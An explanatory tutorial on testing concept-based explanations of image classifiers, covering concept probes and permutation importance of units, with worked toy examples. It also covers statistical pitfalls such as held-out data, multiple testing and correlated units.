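# Testing concept-based explanations of vision networks with permutation importance and top-activating image patches

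## Units, concepts and faithfulness

A concept-based explanation describes how an image-recognition network works in words that people already use for pictures. A simple example is that some component of the network responds to beds. A stronger claim is that the network labels a photograph "bedroom" because of the bed in it. People want these explanations because a trained network consists of millions of numerical weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about which properties of an image affect the output.

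Two common checks on these explanations are permutation importance and patch visualisation. Permutation importance shuffles one component's values across a set of images and measures how much worse a prediction gets. Patch visualisation collects the image regions where the component takes its highest values, and a person names what they have in common. Both checks take little effort, but their results are easy to over-interpret. Much of the over-interpretation comes from treating verbs such as "represents", "detects" and "uses" as interchangeable, when claims that use them require quite different evidence.

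### Layers, units and activation maps

A convolutional classifier passes an image through a stack of layers, each with a set of small filters. A filter slides over the grids of numbers from the previous layer and computes one number at every position, which is high where the local pattern matches the filter's weights. The output of one filter is a channel of the layer, also called a unit or neuron, and its grid of values for an image is its activation map. The last layers turn these maps into one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

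In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a typical vision network with 13 convolutional layers and three further layers on top, trained to sort photographs into 365 scene categories such as "ski resort". Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a 14 × 14 activation map, so a single photograph yields about 100,000 numbers at that layer alone. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect the unit at one position, and it is larger in deeper layers.

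*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) describes a vision transformer that cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector called a patch token. The network also adds position information and puts a learned vector, the class token, at the front. The final state of the class token represents the whole image. Since the network has no stack of sliding filters, a unit is one coordinate of the token vectors, and its activation map is the grid of that coordinate's values over the patch tokens. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches, there are 196 patch tokens and the map is 14 × 14.

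This grid looks like the one from a convolutional network, but it is less reliable as a map. Transformers use attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, so the receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that some patch tokens in large transformers have unusually large norms, and that a classifier given only one of these tokens per image identifies the image's class much better than one given an ordinary token. According to the summary of this research in *Beyond Semantics* (2026), these tokens sit mostly on redundant background patches, and probes are poor at recovering the patch's position or pixels from them. A high value over a stretch of bare wall may therefore reflect the scene as a whole. The 2023 paper proposes adding registers, which are extra tokens that the network can use for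 image-wide information and drops at the output.

### Concept probes and concept activation vectors

To find out whether a layer carries information about beds, researchers train a much smaller model on the layer's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared such models to thermometers because they take a reading at one point without changing the network.

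A concept probe for "bed" starts from a concept image set, here photographs that people have labelled as showing a bed or not. The network processes every photograph with its weights frozen, and the researcher records the activations of one layer. Averaging each activation map over its positions leaves one number per unit, $\bar a_k(x)$ for unit $k$ and image $x$. A logistic regression then learns a weight $w_k$ for each unit and an offset $b$, so that

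$$p(\text{bed}\mid x)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k\,\bar a_k(x)\Big)$$

comes out near 1 on images with beds and near 0 on the rest. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe's accuracy on photographs that it did not train on is the result.

The weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ form a vector in the same space as the layer's activations. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary between "bed" and "no bed" and points in the direction that increases the probe's output fastest. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named it a concept activation vector. They did not average over positions, so their vectors have one entry for every unit at every position. This keeps information about where things are, but it requires 196 times as many weights on a 14 × 14 layer and increases the risk that the probe memorises its training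 images.

Kim and colleagues also used the vector to question the network itself. If $h$ is a class score computed from the layer's activations $f(x)$, and $v$ is the concept vector at unit length, then

$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move a little way towards the concept. Their summary figure is the share of a class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. They warn that a randomly chosen set of images yields a vector too, so they refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keep a concept only if its score differs reliably from one half.

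Probe accuracy needs a similar check, because a probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of large letters built from copies of a different small letter. Probes trained on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A flexible probe can also do well by memorising. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control in which the probe is retrained on randomised labels, and only the margin by which it does better on the real labels counts.

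### Decodable, selective, used

If the "bed" probe does well even against those comparisons, then "bed" is decodable from the layer, meaning that a classifier of this simple kind can predict it from the activations. This doesn't show that any particular unit is selective for beds, which would mean that the unit responds much more strongly to beds than to everything else. It also doesn't show that the network's output depends on any particular unit, which would mean that changing the unit's values would change what the network predicts.

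How selective a unit looks depends on the measure. Bau and colleagues mark the positions where a unit's activation is in its top 1% over all images. They then compare the marked region with the region showing a concept by computing intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Unit 150 of their scene classifier, which was trained without airplane labels, matched airplanes best, with a score of only 9.0%. Yet a single threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airplane photographs from photographs of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

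A small constructed case shows how far decodability and dependence can come apart. A scene classifier chooses between "bedroom" and "other". Its last layer before the output has three units, which respond to beds, bedside lamps and curtains, and take the value 0 or 1. The bedroom score is

0 × bed + 4 × lamp + 3 × curtain − 5,

and a positive score means "bedroom".

| Photograph | Bed unit | Lamp unit | Curtain unit | Bedroom score |
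|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, whole room in view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom, bed out of frame | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Warehouse full of beds | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The bed unit is perfectly selective for beds in these four photographs, so a probe for "bed" that reads this unit gets all four right. But the unit has weight zero in the bedroom score, so changing it cannot alter any prediction. In an ordinary photo collection, images like the warehouse and the cropped bedroom would be rare, so the bed unit would correlate with the label "bedroom" and beds would strongly appear to drive the decision.

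Trained networks rarely contain a property that is decodable but completely unused, though some come close. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested AlexNet on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Linear probes on the convolutional layers recovered the shape with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, where guessing gives 6.25%. Although shape was easier to decode, the network's own answers matched it on only 19.3% of the images, compared with 32.1% for texture. Since some answers did match the shape, the finding is that shape was little used, not that it was unused.

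Networks can carry information they do not need, partly because nothing removes it. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify by one property, such as shape, the irrelevant properties became harder to decode than before training but could still be decoded above chance. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found the same in text models, where a probe could recover a property that the experimenters had assigned as random noise, unrelated to the model's task. Belinkov attributes the problem to training the network and the probe separately, so that the network's original task plays no part once its activations are stored. More accurate probes do not solve this, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, repeats the caution.

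Testing whether a network depends on a unit requires intervening on the network. Bau and colleagues forced units of their scene classifier to output zero and left everything else unchanged. Removing four of the 512 units, the ones that respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. For this task, the network relied on units that match nameable things.

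### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous when important decisions depend on the explanation. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model reached it.

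In the constructed case, it is faithful to say that the network called the image a bedroom because of the lamp and the curtains. Most people would find the bed a more plausible reason, but that explanation is false. Faithfulness also depends on how much an explanation claims. The weaker claim that the layer carries information about beds is true of the same network.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, however many people take part. The same problem affects patch visualisation, which ends with a person looking at pictures and finding that they make sense.

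They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it will go wrong on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. It is more useful to know how far it goes wrong and on which inputs. Formal measures quantify the error. For example, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) tests how well a simple model can rebuild the network's outputs from the explanation alone.

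### Which claim each check addresses

Researchers can run permutation importance in two places, and the two results mean different things. One version shuffles a unit's recorded values across images before giving them to the concept probe. The rise in the probe's loss (its measure of error) shows how much the probe relies on that unit to predict the concept. With the four photographs above, shuffling the bed unit lowers the probe's accuracy from 100% to 50% on average. This calculation doesn't use the classifier's output, so it shows where information about the concept can be decoded, but not whether the classifier depends on that information.

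The other version shuffles the same values inside the network and lets the later layers compute the class scores from them. A rise in the classification loss is evidence that the output depends on the unit. Shuffling the bed unit does not raise this loss. Shuffling the lamp unit has no effect on the "bed" probe but lowers the accuracy of the bedroom predictions from 100% to 75% on average. If a report gives "the permutation importance of unit 12" without naming the loss, the phrase could refer to either quantity.

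Viewing top-activating patches tests only part of a unit's selectivity. The bed unit's top patches would all show beds, but they would give no information about what the unit does at middling values, about beds that leave it at zero, or about whether the classifier uses the unit. Still, a row of beds is the most persuasive evidence of all. The constructed network produces both that row and a high permutation score from the probe while ignoring the bed unit, yet together they seem to complete the case that "the network uses a bed detector to recognise bedrooms".

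### Why a concept may spread over many units

The constructed case gives each concept its own unit, but a network can also represent a concept across several units. If one unit responds equally to beds and sofas and another responds only to sofas, subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's picks out beds, so "bed" is decodable even though neither unit is selective for it.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, give a counting argument for expecting networks to represent concepts by combinations of channels. A layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts a network may need to make sense of a complex scene. The layer that Bau and colleagues studied has 512 units, and they scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. There are too few units to give each concept its own, so the network must represent at least some concepts by combinations. A weakness of this argument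 is that people chose the list of concepts, and a network that ignored most of them could still give each of the others its own unit.

Fong and Vedaldi mostly tested AlexNet, using Broden, a dataset of over 60,000 images with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts. For each concept, they looked for the single filter whose high activations best outlined the concept in the images. They then trained a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer to do the same, and scored both on held-out images. In a second task, they used the filters only to predict whether the concept was present anywhere in the image.

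In the last convolutional layer, the combination of filters matched or beat the best single filter at outlining 75.7% of concepts and at detecting the presence of 88.1%. Even for colours, combinations did up to four times as well. Many of the exceptions seem to come from a shortage of data. Of the 133 concepts that the combination was worse at detecting in that layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training images.

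The number of filters needed varies by concept. For outlining a concept in an image, performance peaked at about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For detecting whether a concept was present, most kinds of concept stopped improving by about 50 filters, and scenes by about 15. The typical concept is therefore spread over several filters, but not evenly over the whole layer. From the third layer on, for around 80% of the concepts, the filters that did well alone were the ones that received large weights in the combinations, so single filters are a fair guide to the combinations.

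Sharing runs in the other direction too. About 15% of the filters in AlexNet's first layer were the best single filter for 20 or more concepts in the outlining task. In the last layer, filter 66 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person might call one concept or three. (A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic.)

All of this is evidence about decodability. A trained combination has more freedom than a single filter, so it may assemble a concept from units that the network's later layers never combine that way. Fong and Vedaldi's comparison is strong evidence against the idea that one unit usually holds all of the layer's information about a concept, but it doesn't show which of that information the network uses.

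Fong and Vedaldi's results for "bedroom" show another way a probe can mislead. They compared the weight vectors of different concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In the presence task, where the probe learns from whole-image labels, the nearest neighbours of "bedroom" were "headboard" (0.90), "bed" (0.85) and "pillow" (0.84). These appear in the same photographs, so the labels don't train the probe to tell them apart. Much of the accuracy of a "bed" probe may therefore come from detecting pillows and headboards. The neighbours change in the outlining task, where the probe has to mark the right pixels. "Dog" is closest to "cat" and "horse" there, but to "muzzle" and "paw" in the presence task. The direction labelled "bed" depends on how the probe was trained as well as on the network.

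## Computing permutation importance for each unit

Computing permutation importance for a concept probe, such as the one for "bed", takes a set of labelled images and a choice of loss.

### The procedure

1. Run $n$ labelled images, none of which the probe trained on, through the frozen network. Store the activations in a table with one row per image and one column per unit.
2. Compute the probe's average loss on this table. This is the baseline, $L_0$.
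3. Choose a unit $k$ and put its column in a random order. Leave the other columns and the labels alone.
4. Compute the average loss on the altered table.
5. Restore the column and repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random orders, $R$ times in all. Average the $R$ losses to get $L_k$.
6. Do the same for every other unit.

The importance of unit $k$ is the rise in loss, $I_k = L_k - L_0$.

After a shuffle, the row for a bedroom image may hold the bed unit's value from a kitchen image. The column still contains the same numbers, so the unit's average and spread don't change, but its values no longer line up with the labels or with the other units. If the probe relied on the unit, the probe's predictions get worse.

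Permutation importance takes little computing with a linear probe, because the network processes each image only once. Replacing the value $a$ with $a'$ changes only one term of the weighted sum, by $w_k(a'-a)$. Ten shuffles of each of 2,048 units on 5,000 images come to about 100 million such updates. Shuffling a unit inside the network takes far more computing, because the later layers have to run again for every shuffle.

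The sign of importance scores varies between tools. The pseudocode in the *Feature Permutation* documentation for the Captum software library subtracts the shuffled error from the baseline error, so the most important features get the most negative scores.

### Differences, ratios and pairs

Permutation importance comes from Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001). A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on a prediction. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. Breiman shuffled the values of one input variable among the left-out examples and reported the percentage increase in misclassification. In one test, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on issue 4 tripled the error. A forest that used only issue 4 had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all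 16.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any prediction model. They write $e_{\text{orig}}$ for the model's expected loss on ordinary data and $e_{\text{switch}}$ for its expected loss when one input comes from a different, independently drawn example. Their main measure is the ratio

$$MR=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}}{e_{\text{orig}}},$$

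and they also give the difference $e_{\text{switch}}-e_{\text{orig}}$. A ratio of 1 means no reliance and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. It can fall below 1 if, for example, the model treats an input as evidence for the outcome when it is really evidence against it.

For a single probe, the difference and the ratio rank the units in the same order, because the baseline is the same for all of them. The choice matters when comparing probes. If shuffling raises one probe's loss from 0.50 to 0.60 and another's from 0.05 to 0.15, both differences are 0.10, but the ratios are 1.2 and 3. The ratio is unstable when the baseline is close to zero and undefined when the baseline is zero, such as the error rate of a probe that classifies every image correctly. Concept whitening, a method that aligns a layer's axes with named concepts, uses the ratio for its importance scores.

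Fisher and colleagues estimate $e_{\text{switch}}$ by giving each image the value from every other image in turn, which makes $n(n-1)$ combinations. A faster estimator splits the images into two halves and swaps the values between them. In Breiman's single shuffle, some images may get their own value back. On average one image does, so the expected rise in error is too small by a factor of $1-1/n$. This is negligible for 2,000 images but not for the four photographs in the constructed bedroom case, where the accuracy of the "bed" probe falls to 33% when averaged over pairs of different photographs and to 50% when averaged over all possible shuffles.

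### What to move in a convolutional layer

A convolutional unit produces a grid of values for each image, so "shuffling the unit" could mean several things. If the probe uses only the average or maximum of each activation map, shuffling whole maps between images gives the same inputs as shuffling those averages or maxima directly.

When a probe has a separate weight for every position, all 196 values of a 14 × 14 map should move together from one image to another. Shuffling each position independently would combine values from up to 196 images into each map, and the loss would then also reflect how the probe handles maps that no image produces. Rearranging the positions within one image's map tests whether the probe uses location, and has no effect on a probe that reads averages.

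Captum's `LayerFeaturePermutation` shuffles a layer's activations. Its basic shuffle function draws one random order of the images and applies it to every value in the chosen group, which is correct for a whole map. The function raises an error on a batch of one image, since there is no other image to swap values with.

Captum shuffles within a batch, the set of images it processes together. This can hide a unit's importance if the images are in a meaningful order. If all the bed photographs come before the others, for example, most batches contain only one kind. The shuffle then swaps a unit's values between photographs of the same kind, so even a perfect bed unit scores close to zero. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds unneeded inputs in Pinterest's recommendation models. The system also shuffles within batches, but it randomises the order of the data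 first because stored tables are usually sorted by something like time of arrival.

### Which loss to use

Breiman measured permutation importance by counting misclassifications. According to *The HPFOREST Procedure*, SAS's manual for its commercial version of random forests, Breiman and Cutler dropped this measure in 2003 because it is too volatile when there are many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus the highest predicted probability among the other classes.

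Misclassification rate has the same weakness for a probe that takes hundreds of units as input, since it changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold. If shuffling a unit lowers the predicted probability of "bed" on a bed photograph from 0.95 to 0.80, the prediction is still correct, so the rate stays the same. Cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises in training, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, and here it rises from 0.05 to 0.22. Cross-entropy is a sensible default for a concept probe, but a few confident mistakes can dominate it, because an image whose true label gets a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9.

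For rare concepts, whether shuffling appears to help or hurt the model can depend on the performance measure. Arun and colleagues shuffled 189 groups of inputs together in a model that predicts clicks. AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, improved by 2.0%. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to how many of the top-ranked examples are truly positive, got 3.8% worse. A report of permutation importance should therefore state which measure it used.

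### What the number means for a linear probe

With squared error, it is possible to work out exactly what permutation importance measures. Code the label $y$ as 1 for "bed" and 0 for "no bed", and let the probe predict $\hat y = b+\sum_j w_j a_j$. The residual $r=y-\hat y$ is the part of the label that the probe misses. Write $w$ and $a$ for the weight and value of the unit to be shuffled, and $a'$ for the value it receives from an independent image. The prediction changes by $w(a'-a)$, so the new residual is $r+w(a-a')$ and its square is

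$$r^2+2wr(a-a')+w^2(a-a')^2.$$

The first term is the original loss, so the expected rise is the average of the other two. Two independent draws from the same distribution differ by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$ in expected squared distance, which makes the last term $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$. In the middle term, $a'$ is independent of $r$, so the average of $r(a-a')$ is $E[ra]-E[r]E[a]$, the covariance of the residual and the unit. Therefore

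$$e_{\text{switch}}-e_{\text{orig}}=2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)+2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,a).$$

Fisher and colleagues prove an equivalent formula for the ratio, written in terms of the covariances between the inputs and the outcome.

The covariance term vanishes, leaving $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$, if the probe is a least-squares fit on the same population that supplies the test images. Least-squares weights minimise the squared error, so no unit has any remaining linear relation to the residual. If one did, a small change in its weight would reduce the error further.

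Here is the result for three units in such a probe:

| Unit | Weight | Variance | Importance, $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 |

If unit A has twice the weight of unit B, but B's values vary twice as much, shuffling either one worsens the predictions equally. Ranking by weight would still put A well ahead of B. If a third unit, C, varies the most but has zero weight in the probe, ranking by variance would put it first. A weight also depends on the scale of its unit, since doubling a unit's activations and halving its weight leaves every prediction the same.

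In this idealised case, shuffling is unnecessary, because multiplying the size of each weight by the unit's standard deviation gives the same ranking. Most real probes use logistic regression, for which the formula isn't exact. Many also penalise large weights, which leaves some covariance between the units and the residual. The largest departure from the ideal case comes from fitting the probe on one set of images and applying it to another.

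### Why the images must be held out

Suppose unit $k$ is noise, unrelated to beds and to every other unit. With a few hundred training images and 2,048 units, the fit will still give it some weight $w$, because its values happen to match a few labels. On the training images, least squares makes the covariance term zero, so the importance is $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$, which is positive even though the unit is unrelated to beds. For example, a weight of 0.1 and a variance of 4 give an importance of 0.08.

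The coincidence does not carry over to new images. There, the unit is related to the residual only through the noise it adds to the prediction, so $\mathrm{Cov}(r,a)=-w\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$. The covariance term becomes $-2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$ and cancels the first term. The noise unit therefore has an average importance of zero on held-out images, since shuffling removes no useful information from the prediction.

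The cancellation depends on the unit being uncorrelated with the others. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows for linear models that, with a fixed training set, a useless variable correlated with other variables keeps a non-zero importance however large the test set is. This happens because errors in the fitted weights of the other variables enter the covariance term.

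Fisher and colleagues are less strict about holding data out. They prove a bound on the estimation error that holds for all models in a sufficiently simple class at once, so with enough data one can train a model and measure the importance of its inputs on the same examples. A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training images is unlikely to meet those conditions.

### Repeats and error bars

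A unit's measured importance varies with the random order used in the shuffle and with the images in the test set. Averaging over $R$ independent shuffles divides the variance from shuffling by $R$, but does not reduce the variance from the choice of the $n$ test images.

Arun and colleagues measured this trade-off on 381 groups of inputs. When they increased the number of examples from 15,000 to 150,000, the typical standard deviation between shuffles fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2 (the square root of ten is 3.16). At the larger size, the ranking from one shuffle had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the average of the other nine. One shuffle of 150,000 examples also matched a reference ranking from 1.5 million examples better than ten shuffles of 15,000 did, with a rank correlation 0.11 to 0.28 higher for the same amount of computation. They still recommend three to five repeats for small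 samples, and their evidence concerns rankings, so the importance value of any one input may be less reliable.

Concept image sets are usually small. Repeating the shuffle takes almost no compute with a linear probe, so there is little reason to stop at one, but more shuffles cannot make up for a shortage of images. If only 20 test photographs show the concept, a thousand shuffles will measure a unit's importance precisely on those 20, but the result may not hold for other photographs of the concept. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) likewise reports that the choice of examples contributes more variance than the number of shuffles.

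An error bar should therefore reflect the variation between images. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (2019) computes the change in loss on each example, divides the standard deviation of these changes by $\sqrt n$ to get a standard error, and uses the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. If the mean rise is 0.020 and the standard deviation is 0.30, then 2,000 images give an interval from 0.007 to 0.033. With 500 images, the interval runs from −0.006 to 0.046, which includes zero. Computing the spread over ten repeats of the shuffle would give a much narrower bar, because it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from using a limited sample of images.

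Even the wider interval doesn't account for variation in the probe, which would have different weights if it were trained on different photographs. Researchers can measure this variation by refitting the probe on many random subsets of the training data. Because the subsets overlap, the results are more alike than independent ones would be, and the usual formula gives intervals that are too narrow. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, compares these intervals with ones corrected for the overlap using a method by Nadeau and Bengio. The corrected intervals are far wider but can still contain the true value less often than they should.

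### A null distribution from shuffled labels

An alternative to an error bar is to ask how large a unit's importance would be if the concept had nothing to do with the layer. The researcher shuffles the labels "bed" and "no bed" across all the images, fits a new probe to the shuffled training labels, and computes every unit's importance on the held-out images. Repeating this $B$ times gives each unit a collection of $B$ scores that arose by chance. If $m$ of them are at least as high as the unit's real score, then the p-value is

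$$p=\frac{1+m}{1+B}.$$

The refit is essential because a probe picks up accidental weights when it fits noise, and these are a main source of misleading scores. Keeping the original probe and shuffling only the test labels would leave them out. Belinkov describes a randomised-label control for probe accuracy that relies on the same principle.

This null distribution is also limited because it describes a layer in which no unit carries information about beds. In a real layer some units do, and the question is whether a particular unit adds to the probe's performance. A unit that doesn't help the probe can still exceed the chance scores if it is correlated with units that do.

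### Testing thousands of units

ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has 2,048 units in its last layer before the class scores. Testing each unit at the 5% level would produce about 102 false positives (2,048 × 0.05) if none of them mattered. A researcher who finds 150 units that are "significant" for the concept "bed" may therefore have found mostly chance results. Repeating the search for 1,200 concepts, about as many as the Broden dataset labels, would produce roughly 123,000 false positives.

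The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but each unit then needs a p-value under 0.000024, which takes about 41,000 refits on shuffled labels. Another method controls the same risk with less computation by recording only the highest importance among all the units in each refit. A unit passes if its real score exceeds 95% of these maxima, and about a thousand refits are enough to estimate that threshold.

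The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position $i$ at which $p_{(i)}\le 0.05\,i/M$, and accepts every unit up to that position. If 100 of 2,048 units pass, the threshold is about 0.0024, which is 100 times Bonferroni's. The basic guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, which may not be true for units in the same layer.

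Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used this procedure to compare explanations from 11 vision models. After the correction, 42 of their 90 tests for an effect of model size were significant, but most of the effects were negligible to small. The same can happen with units, because with enough images even a tiny rise in loss will be statistically significant. Reports should therefore give the size of each unit's importance alongside its p-value.

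### Shuffling pixels instead of units

Cedro and Chlebus also used permutation importance as one of their five explanation methods, but they shuffled parts of the input image. They divided each 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. For each patch, they exchanged the pixels at that location between the images in a batch, ran the model again and recorded the change in its performance. This produced a 14 × 14 grid of scores.

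A map of patch-importance scores is easy to confuse with a unit's activation map because the two can have exactly the same shape. Shuffling a pixel patch measures how much the model depends on that location in the image, through all of its units together. To measure how much a probe or network depends on one unit across all locations, you shuffle that unit instead. You therefore can't tell from a high score for the patches over a bed which unit responds to the bed, or whether any single unit does.

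Cedro and Chlebus checked their maps against hand-drawn outlines of the relevant region. If an outline covered $K$ pixels, they took the $K$ highest-scoring pixels and measured the fraction that fell inside it. On photographs of pets, the patch-shuffling maps scored between 0.29 and 0.37. Randomly chosen pixels would score about 0.30, because the animals cover 29.7% of the average image. Yet most of the models classified these photographs almost perfectly. A plausible reason for the low map scores is that one patch rarely matters when the other 195 still show most of the animal. A low score for a patch is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its content, and the same problem arises for units that duplicate each other.

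### Ranking neurons in a keyword-spotting network

In *A Comparison of Temporal Encoders for Neuromorphic Keyword Spotting with Few Neurons*, Nilsson, Juny Pina and colleagues (2023) used permutation importance outside vision, with a procedure close to the one for concept probes. They studied networks that recognise a spoken digit, such as "one", among other digits. The neurons in these networks communicate in brief spikes. The input was 32 channels that marked the strongest frequencies in the recording, and further layers of neurons, called encoders, responded to the timing of spikes on nearby channels.

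Nilsson and colleagues counted each neuron's spikes in each recording and used the counts as inputs to a logistic regression. The regression is effectively a concept probe, with "the word is *one*" as the concept and spike counts in place of averaged activation maps. They fitted it on the training recordings, then shuffled each neuron's counts across the test recordings. In two of the three encoder layers, the highest-ranked neurons were three to four times as important as the input channels. The researchers took this to support the idea that encoders extract useful information about timing.

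The accuracy results give less support. A classifier separated the training recordings perfectly with the encoders, compared with 79% to 96% accuracy with the input channels alone, but the encoders did not clearly improve accuracy on the test recordings. Selecting up to ten neurons, mostly by permutation importance, worked slightly better than using one, but ten encoder neurons were not clearly better than ten input channels.

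Overfitting is probably part of the explanation. The combined classifier had 542 inputs and only 444 training recordings, so it could easily find weights that separated the training set perfectly. Shuffling a neuron's values across held-out recordings still correctly measures how much that classifier relies on the neuron. It doesn't measure how well another classifier could do without the neuron. The encoders compute their spikes from the input channels, so much of the same information was available in those channels.

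Breiman had seen a similar pattern in medical data on diabetes. Variable 8 had the second-highest importance, after variable 2. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%. Adding the lower-ranked variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation was that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, so a forest given both uses both, even though variable 8 adds little.

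## Correlated units and unrealistic activations

The activations of units in the same layer often rise and fall together, because the units take the same feature maps as input and because photographs that show a bed, for example, usually show pillows too. This correlation can distort permutation importance by hiding units that matter and by making scores depend on combinations of activations that no image produces.

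### A unit and its copy

Suppose a least-squares probe for "bed" gives a weight of 1 to a unit whose values have a variance of 1. By the formula $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$, the unit's importance is 2. Now suppose the layer contains two identical copies of the unit, and the probe gives each a weight of 0.5. Every prediction stays the same, but shuffling one copy gives an importance of only 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. With ten copies at a weight of 0.1, each would have an importance of 0.02, and all ten would rank below an unrelated unit with the same variance and a weight of 0.2.

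Shuffling both copies in the same order restores the importance of 2, because each image then receives both values from the same other image, so the pair behaves like the original unit. Shuffling each copy in a separate random order gives only 1.5, because the average of two independent values varies less than a single value.

Real units are rarely exact copies. If two units each have a variance of 1, a weight of 0.5 and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, shuffling them together gives a score of $1+\rho$, while the scores from shuffling each one separately always add up to 1. The stronger the correlation, the more the separate scores understate what the pair contributes.

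How a probe divides weight between copies depends on its training. With exact copies, the predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the training data cannot determine the split. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. If the weights sum to 1, their squares sum to 0.5 for an even split and 1 when one copy has all the weight, so ridge spreads the weight equally. A lasso penalty adds a multiple of the absolute weights, which sum to 1 in both cases, so the split can depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the software updates the weights. If the copies differ slightly, the lasso tends to put the weight on the one that fits the training labels a little better, and a new sample of photographs may shift the weight to the other.

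Without a penalty, the weights could even have opposite signs:

| Weights of the two copies | Importance of copy 1 | Importance of copy 2 | Importance of both, shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 and −4 | 50 | 32 | 2 |

All three probes make identical predictions on every image, so correlation can inflate an importance score as well as understate it. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (2023) describes both errors in random forests.

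### Activations that no image produces

The score of 50 in the last row comes from combinations of activations that never occur in real photographs. On every real photograph the two copies have the same value, so their large, opposite weights mostly cancel. Shuffling one copy gives them different values, and the prediction can be far off. The same problem occurs in milder form whenever units are correlated. If a bed unit and a pillow unit are usually active together, shuffling the pillow unit produces many rows with a strong bed response and no pillow response. The loss on those rows depends on how the model extrapolates where it had little or no training data.

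*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status to measure its importance requires the model to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated data in which they knew how much each input mattered. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The inputs were independent except for two with a weight of 1, whose correlation they set to 0 or 0.9. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on 2,000 examples, then ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

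With no correlation, all three models ranked the inputs in the order of their true weights. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked the two correlated inputs above the three others with the same weight, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2. The linear model still ranked the inputs correctly. In a further test, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 5,000 removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

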